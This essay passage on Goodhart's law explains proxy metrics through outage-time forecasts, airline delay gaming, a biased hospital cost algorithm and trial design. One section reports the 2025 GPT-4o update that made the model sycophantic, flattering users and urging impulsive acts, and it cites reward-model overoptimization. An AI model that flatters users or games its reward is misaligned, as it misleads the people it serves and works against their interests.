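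These results are hard to apply directly. To know how long the tail is, a utility would have to measure the true benefit of some of its highest-scoring methods, but it adopted the score because it couldn't measure that benefit. The theory does justify distrusting a method that scores far above all the others, even if the score has been reliable until then.

### Airlines and the fifteenth minute

Since 1987 the US Department of Transportation has collected the delay, in minutes, of every flight by large airlines, but it ranks the airlines by the share of their flights that arrive 15 minutes or more behind schedule. A flight 14 minutes late counts as on time, and one 16 minutes late counts the same as one three hours late.

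In February 1995, Continental Airlines began paying every full-time employee $65 for each month it finished in the top five of the ten ranked airlines. TWA introduced a similar bonus in June 1996. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe's 2011 working paper, *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, investigated what the employees did and is the source of the figures here.

The researchers studied 3,067,533 flights by seven airlines between 1995 and 1998. For each flight, they used the touchdown time and the time that flight usually needed to reach the gate to estimate the delay employees could have expected at landing. They checked whether planes heading for a delay of about 15 minutes taxied to the gate faster than the same airline's other flights at the same airport on the same day.

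At Continental, flights heading for a delay of 15 to 16 minutes took 13% less time to taxi to the gate than flights heading for a delay of less than 10 minutes, saving about 47 seconds out of an average of six minutes. Taxi times fell less for much later flights, whose passengers had the most to gain from a quick arrival. The flights heading for a 15-to-16-minute delay were also 11 percentage points more likely to arrive exactly one minute sooner than expected, which otherwise happened about 20% of the time. TWA's results were similar after it introduced the bonus, but its taxi times had shown no such pattern before.

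Another comparison paired flights by the same airline that landed at the same airport in the same minute, with one heading for a delay of more than 25 minutes. At Continental, the very late plane was almost 13 percentage points less likely to have the shorter trip to the gate when the other plane was near the threshold than when the other was less than 10 minutes late. The researchers found no sign that the very late planes were slower than usual, so the crews seem to have hurried the planes near the threshold without holding up the very late ones.

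Employees apparently recorded arrival times by hand on a minority of planes, which the researchers estimated at about 19% of Continental's fleet and 9% of TWA's. The pattern was strongest on those planes, which suggests that employees recorded some 15-minute delays as 14 minutes. It also appeared on planes that reported automatically, so part of the improvement was genuine.

The ranking alone didn't produce this behavior. Employees optimized the proxy when they had a realistic chance of earning a bonus. Airlines without a bonus showed no sign of it, and neither did three airlines that introduced bonuses between 2003 and 2009. Those three paid only for first or second place (in one case only for first) in a ranking of 17 to 20 airlines. Continental's employees had earned their bonus in ten of the first twelve months, while employees at the three later airlines earned theirs once between them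 in their first years.

Even at Continental, the incentive looks weak in theory. *How do firms respond to quality disclosure requirements?* (American Economic Association, 2015) points out that the ranking covers about 500,000 flights a month, so any single flight is unlikely to matter and each crew could leave the effort to others. The article suggests that other reforms introduced at the same time may have helped. The published study, *Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices* (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, 2015), also concludes that airlines' responses differed in line with their internal practices.

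This is adversarial Goodhart, more precisely a cobra effect, although none of the employees needed to wish passengers harm. The department wanted punctual flights, the airlines wanted a good rank and the employees wanted $65. In simulations by Forbes and colleagues, saving seconds on selected flights could move an airline up at least one place in the ranking, though a passenger who chose the airline for that reason would have gained almost nothing.

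An airline sets its own schedule, so it can also improve its on-time record without flying any faster. Forbes, Lederman and Wither (2019) note in *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets* that lengthening the scheduled flight time makes more flights count as on time. A utility pads its restoration times in the same way.

A utility that paid its repair crews according to the Customer Satisfaction Impact score would recreate the airlines' threshold. Crews would have reason to rush to an outage that was about to overrun its announced time by ten minutes. Once it had overrun, the score would drop by the full 5 points whether the outage lasted another hour or another day, so the crew would do best to leave that street until last.

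### Health costs in place of health needs

A proxy can fail even when nobody cheats. Many American hospitals use software to choose patients for programs that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

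The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its software ranked them by how much their care was likely to cost. Cost is a plausible proxy for need, since sick people need expensive treatment. Although the cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, Black patients had generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, in part because they had poorer access to care.

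The hospital automatically referred patients to the program if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and co-authors calculated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, the share of Black patients among those automatically referred would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Of the four variants, this is closest to the regressional one. The proxy contains the goal plus another factor, so selecting the highest scores selects for both. But the other factor was access to care, which differed systematically rather than randomly between groups of patients, so more data would not have averaged it out. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as an ignored additional cause, a second influence on the metric unrelated to the goal.

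The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to test a score that combined predicted costs with predicted health. The bias fell by 84%, measured by how many more chronic illnesses Black patients had than white patients with the same score. The repair was possible because the records also contained the number of chronic illnesses, a better measure of need that anyone could use to check the costs.

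A utility could make the hospital's mistake by estimating the harm of restoring power late from claims for spoiled food. Claims depend on losses, but also on whether people know about the scheme, keep receipts and have time to fill in a form. A model could predict claims perfectly and still favor the neighborhoods that file the most.

### Thumbs up for agreement

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of what was good for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

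OpenAI trains such models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several responses to a request, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and their relative weights affect how the trained model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

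A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment is that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Its account therefore supports the claim that thumbs-up data contributed to the problem, but not an estimate of how much.

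Before release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and the company released the new version. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

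The user trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured approval, which the model had been trained to earn. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. A utility can have the same problem if it derives both its training loss and its evaluation score from one satisfaction survey, because the model can learn the survey's errors in training and then score well for repeating them.

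This case mainly shows causal Goodhart. Approval is a fair proxy for helpfulness because helpful answers earn it, but agreeing with the user also earns approval without making the answer more helpful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained on a learned imitation of human judgments, gives a similar example using answer length. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but a model that learns to write longer answers to raise its score doesn't become more informative. Extremal Goodhart probably played a part too, since a little warmth may help a conversation that a lot of it would ruin. Adversarial Goodhart fits less well because the users who pressed the button were giving their honest opinion.

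In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring satisfaction later helps when people come to regret an answer they liked at first, but it helps less when they never discover the harm. The family that threw out its food because of a padded announcement would probably give the same high rating a month later, since it still wouldn't know about the median estimate.

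OpenAI went further in its second statement and said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, invite volunteers to try some versions early, and treat behavior problems as grounds for stopping a release. It also committed to acting on qualitative warnings even when user trials look good. A utility could adopt the same rule by letting an experienced dispatcher hold back a forecasting model with excellent scores.

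## Testing whether a loss function tracks what users want

A dispatcher who doubts a bad model can stop its use, but those doubts can't establish that a loss function tracks what users want. To establish that, the utility needs tests that the loss function could fail. The easiest tests involve rescoring old forecasts under different assumptions. In the most demanding test, the utility gives households different announcements and records what they do.

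### Changing the weights

Bogireddy and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the constants from the customer survey by rescoring saved predictions with asymmetry ratios of 3, 5 and 8 and thresholds of 4, 8 and 12 hours. The models ranked in the same order every time, so a manager choosing among these finished models doesn't need to know whether 5 was the right ratio.

That is a fairly easy test to pass. Every competing model that could use a custom loss had been trained with the same ratio of 5, so those models probably tend to err in the same direction. The ratio matters most when forecasters tend to err in different directions, like the dispatcher and the website, whose ranking reverses at a ratio of 1.65. The check also didn't vary the weight of 2 for large over-predictions.

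More importantly, the researchers did not retrain the models, as they point out themselves. Retraining would change the announcements. If the power fails at noon in the running example, the Exelon formula leads to these announced times:

| Threshold | Ratio 3 | Ratio 5 | Ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5:04 pm | 7:12 pm | 9:27 pm |
| 8 hours | 8:00 pm | 8:00 pm | 8:07 pm |
| 12 hours | 8:19 pm | 10:45 pm | midnight |

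The same model could rank first in all nine cells while the time customers are told varies by almost seven hours. Lowering the untested weight from 2 to 1 removes the threshold and moves the announcement at Exelon's own settings from 8 pm to 10:45 pm.

A more informative check is to recalculate the announcement for every setting. Ye (2026), in *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization*, did this for parcel deliveries by estimating a distribution of delivery times and deriving a single date from it. Weighting late errors more heavily identified more of the late deliveries, but at large weights the overall error exceeded that of an ordinary regression model. A utility could plot a similar tradeoff for its managers, who would still have to decide which point on the curve customers prefer.

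### Changing the deadline

Households also differ in the deadlines they face. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) introduced the *Murphy diagram*, a chart that compares forecasters across all possible deadlines at once.

Suppose a household must leave home if the outage will last longer than *t* hours, and it leaves whenever the announced duration is longer than *t*. Leaving needlessly has a loss of 1, staying when it should have left has a loss of *a* (the asymmetry ratio), and a correct decision has a loss of 0. A Murphy diagram plots the average loss against *t*, with one curve for each forecaster.

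Ehm and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every consistent score for a given quantile is a weighted mix of these simple penalties. Pinball loss weights all deadlines equally, so it corresponds to the area under the curve. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster does at least as well under every consistent score for that quantile, however the deadlines are weighted.

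The dispatcher announces 3.6 hours for quick repairs and 17.9 for slow ones, while the website always announces 6. A few points on their curves show how the comparison works:

| Household's deadline | Dispatcher, ratio 5 | Website, ratio 5 | Dispatcher, ratio 1 | Website, ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 4 hours | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 10 hours | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
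| 20 hours | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

At a ratio of 5, the dispatcher is at least as good as the website for every deadline, including those not shown. At a ratio of 1, the curves cross, so a household worried about its refrigerator should follow the dispatcher, and one with a ten-hour deadline should follow the website. Each diagram holds the ratio fixed, so a utility that is unsure of the ratio needs to draw several diagrams.

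Murphy diagrams can distinguish between forecasters who look equally reliable. Ehm and colleagues compared two methods of predicting the 90% quantile of wind speed over 5,136 hours. The wind stayed below the forecast 89.7% of the time with the first method and 90.9% with the second. But the first method's forecasts were lower on average (9.2 meters per second against 9.7), and its Murphy curve was better. The equivalent for a utility would be padding its time estimates less while being late equally often. In another comparison of professional forecasts of US inflation with a consumer survey, the curves crossed and the differences were within sampling error at every threshold.

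### What a wrong ratio costs

If the utility can't find the true ratio, it can at least calculate how much a mistake would matter. Let a be the true ratio and b the ratio used in training, so the forecast in the running example is x = 6 × ln(b + 1). A share 1/(b + 1) of outages outlast it, by 6 hours on average, which makes the average lateness 6/(b + 1). The average error, x − 6, equals average earliness minus average lateness, so the average earliness is x − 6 + 6/(b + 1). Multiplying the lateness by a and adding the earliness gives

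average loss = 6 × [ln(b + 1) − 1 + (a + 1)/(b + 1)].

The loss is smallest when b equals a. The percentages below show how far each choice is above that minimum:

| Ratio used in training | Loss if the true ratio is 2 | Loss if the true ratio is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the median) | 7.2 (+9%) | 16.2 (+50%) |
| 2 | 6.6 (best) | 12.6 (+17%) |
| 3.5 | 7.0 (+7%) | 11.0 (+3%) |
| 5 | 7.8 (+18%) | 10.8 (best) |

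If customers' true ratio is 2, a utility that trains with 5 does worse than one that ignores the asymmetry and announces the median. The mistake is also large relative to progress in forecasting. In this example, it increases the loss by more than 11.3%, which was the median advantage of Exelon's model over its best machine-learning rival.

Training with a ratio of b = 5 gives a lower loss than predicting the median only if the true ratio is above 2.3, where the two losses are equal. A ratio of 2 needs less evidence, because it beats the median whenever the true ratio is above 1.4. A utility that considers 2 and 5 equally likely, and is sure that an hour early adds 1 unit of loss, should train with their average, 3.5. Its loss will then be at most 7% higher than if it knew the true ratio.

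An error in the penalty ratio matters much less when the crew knows roughly how long the repair will take. For a repair that is certain to last between 3 and 5 hours, using a ratio of 5 when the true ratio is 2 adds 0.08 units to the expected loss, compared with 1.16 in the running example.

### Predicting new ratings

None of these calculations involves a customer. To test whether the loss measures anything customers care about, the utility could keep its formula unchanged through the next storms and check whether households with a higher loss give lower ratings, complain more often and regret more of their decisions.

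Published surveys would pass an easy version of this test. Electrical Contractor's *Better Communication Improves Utility Customer Satisfaction* cites a J.D. Power survey in which business customers gave an average rating of 729 out of 1,000 when power returned by the estimated time and 576 when it returned later. The research firm Escalent reports that customers whose power came back later than estimated rated their utility's safety and reliability lower than customers who received no information did.

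Both findings fit a heavy penalty for lateness, but the first could just reflect longer outages. In the earlier example, some customers ignored the announcement and rated only the length of the outage. Their ratings would still have a correlation of −0.97 with a pinball loss with a ratio of 5, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. A utility that saw this would think the loss measured satisfaction almost perfectly. It should therefore check whether the loss predicts ratings better than the length of the outage does. For these customers, adding the loss to a prediction based on length would not improve it.

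The new data should also come from different kinds of storms and customers. Automatic scores for computer-written text can agree with human judgments in one field but not in another. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites scores whose correlation with human judgments was between 0.45 and 0.59 for news summaries but between −0.03 and 0.11 for biomedical ones.

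A score fitted to people's ratings can work less well on cases unlike the ones they rated. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) found that translation scores fitted to human ratings lost much of their advantage over simple text-matching rules when the texts were biomedical. Scores that paired a language model with a fixed algorithm, without being fitted to ratings, showed no such drop, but scores produced by prompting a language model showed a very large one. A tolerance curve fitted to ratings from summer thunderstorms could likewise fail in an ice storm, when a cold house forces people to leave sooner. To test for this, the utility should build the curve without data from certain storms and certain groups, such as small businesses or people with medical equipment, and then check it against them. Setting aside random customers instead would leave the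 same storms in both sets of data.

Ratings alone would miss a family that unknowingly threw out good food, so the test has to include users' decisions. In *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals*, Bastianin, Galeotti and Manera (2018) ran a similar test for call centers, where a low forecast leaves callers waiting and a high one leaves staff idle. They judged forecasts by a flexible asymmetric loss and by how much money a manager would earn from using them. However, they wrote the manager's asymmetric preferences into the pay scheme, so agreement between the two measures can't confirm those preferences. A utility would need households to report their own costs.

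If a loss function passed tests against ratings, complaints and decisions, we would have some reason to trust it for announcements like those customers have already heard. It could still fail once a model optimizes it and the announcements change.

### Learning from past experiments

Technology companies face a similar problem on a much larger scale. They test changes on randomly chosen users for a few weeks but care about longer-term results, such as whether people are still customers after six months. They therefore judge most tests by a proxy they can measure sooner, and they can check how good each proxy has been using their archives of past tests.

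In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal).

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, "noise" is the variance of the measurement error in one test, and "signal" is how much the true effects on the proxy vary from test to test.

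The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. Suppose satisfaction ratings have an r of 0.5 and noise a quarter as large as the signal, while households' reported costs have an r of 0.8 and noise three times as large as the signal. Ratings are the better proxy, with a quality of 0.45 against 0.40 for costs. With four times as many households, the noise falls by a factor of four and costs become the better proxy, with a quality of 0.60 against 0.49 for ratings.

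Tripuraneni and colleagues applied their method to 307 tests of a recommendation system. Their best combination of three proxies had a quality of 0.30. If the effects follow a normal distribution centered on zero, as their model approximately assumes, the proxy and the true outcome would move in the same direction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many of the disagreements would involve tiny effects, where a wrong decision does little harm. The method also assumes that new tests resemble the old ones, which stops being true if a company starts designing changes to raise the proxy.

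A proxy can look better than it is because the same people supply both the proxy and the outcome it is meant to predict. If one group in a test happens to contain more loyal customers, both its ratings and its later trust will be higher, even if the change being tested had no effect. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) shows that this exaggerated the link between a short-term and a long-term metric at Netflix.

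In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by splitting the customers in each test into two groups. They use one group to choose the winning version and the other to measure how well it did. Using this method on 123 past Netflix tests, they estimated that a new decision rule would have increased the total gain by 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule.

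Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, examined 69 candidate proxies in 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando. The apparent benefit of choosing by an uncorrected ranking was 0.249 when the customers were split, but 0.562 when data from the same customers were used both to decide a test and to measure its result. Subtracting the shared noise, the usual correction, made the rankings worse. In simulations based on these experiments, the most aggressive correction lowered the chance of putting two proxies in the right order from 82% to 64%. Even 262 experiments were too few, because the long-term outcome was so noisy. A utility that has never randomized an announcement is in a much weaker position and shouldn't expect to rank dozens of possible losses.

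### When the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

The *surrogate paradox* occurs when a treatment improves a proxy that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives conditions that together rule it out. Roughly, higher proxy values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the proxy, and the treatment must not harm the outcome among people with the same proxy value.

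A padded forecast can violate the last condition because it can affect a family's costs directly, by changing what the family does. The family in the earlier example leaves home if the announced time is later than 10 pm. Among families who hear "4:10 pm" and stay, those whose power returns early are happier and never need a hotel, so high ratings go with low costs. Announcing 10:45 pm instead reduces the share of late returns from 50% to 17% and probably raises ratings. But the family now leaves every time, and its average cost rises from $57 to $100.

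*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects seldom have opposite signs. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, for example, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

In one exception, Facebook removed some of its penalties for clickbait for a random group of users, and their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. In another, it limited notifications to relevant ones, and people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Padding is more like clickbait than like a typical product change, since both depend on people continuing to believe something they may learn from experience to doubt.

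An online retailer's experiment, which changed promised delivery times but not actual deliveries, shows why a trial should measure more than satisfaction. According to Goizueta Business School's *Optimizing the delivery speed promise can boost sales*, a more cautious promise lowered customer satisfaction, contrary to what defenders of padded delivery estimates would expect. A faster promise raised sales and left satisfaction unchanged, but overly optimistic promises led to more returns when deliveries were late, an effect that satisfaction scores alone would not have shown.

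Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a proxy.

### A trial for restoration times

A utility could run such an experiment with a model that estimates the whole distribution of each outage's length. It would randomly assign customers to hear the median, the 70th percentile or the 5/6 quantile, which are 4:10 pm, 7:13 pm and 10:45 pm in the running example. Outages would be equally long on average in all three groups, so outage length could not explain a difference between them. Customers would stay in the same group for several outages, unlike the Chicago hospital experiment, where each announcement ran for one week.

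Before the trial starts, the utility should write down what its loss predicts. The running example gives these average losses:

| True ratio | Median | 70th percentile | 5/6 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 |

The median should do best if the true ratio is below about 1.5, the 70th percentile if it is between 1.5 and 3.4, and the 5/6 quantile if it is higher. A loss with a ratio of 5 fails the test if households do best with one of the shorter announcements.

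The utility would measure three things:

- **Satisfaction:** a rating a few days after each outage.
- **Decisions:** which steps the household took because of the announced time, and what any needless ones cost.
- **Trust:** when the household really expects the power back, asked during the outage. If people told "10:45 pm" start to answer "about 7", they have learned to subtract the padding.

The required number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For a difference of d standard deviations, the usual formula is

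people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For d = 0.1, the test needs about 1,570 people per group. If ratings out of ten have a standard deviation of 2.5, a sample that size would be enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a point. Allowing for three comparisons between the groups raises the number to about 2,100. The sample needed to test decisions is similar, since about 1,770 people per group would be enough to detect a rise in needless departures from 10% to 13%.

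These figures assume that households' ratings are independent. But neighbors lose power together and would compare the times they were given, so the utility should assign whole circuits to a group. Suppose 50 households on each circuit answer the survey, and 2% of the variation in ratings comes from differences between circuits. The requirement of 1,570 then roughly doubles, to 3,100 people on 63 circuits per group. If only one household in five answers, about 15,500 households per group have to lose power. A large utility could reach that number in a bad season, but following people through three or four outages might take years. The utility should also compare complaints from all customers, since an announcement that makes people furious may change who answers the survey.

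The utility should give customers who rely on medical equipment all three times and leave them out of the comparison, because hearing only the median could put them in danger. The results would then not apply to these customers, and the utility would have to base its forecasts for them on other evidence.

If the 5/6 quantile led to the highest ratings but also the most needless departures, a loss fitted to ratings would not track what users want, even if it had predicted satisfaction well. If the 5/6 quantile's lead in ratings disappeared by the third outage while households came to expect earlier restoration, the benefit would have depended on people believing the padded time. If it stayed ahead on ratings, decisions and trust, that would be strong evidence for a ratio above 3.4 among those customers. It would not justify announcing the 95% quantile, because no household in the trial had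 been given that estimate.

After the trial, the utility could keep a few circuits in each group to detect changes in customers' reactions. Ratings are much cheaper than interviews about decisions, and they arrive after every storm. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) shows in simulations that a weighted combination of a proxy and the true outcome can lead to much better choices than either alone. The utility could combine its ratings and interviews in the same way, giving ratings more weight the more closely they tracked households' decisions in the trial.
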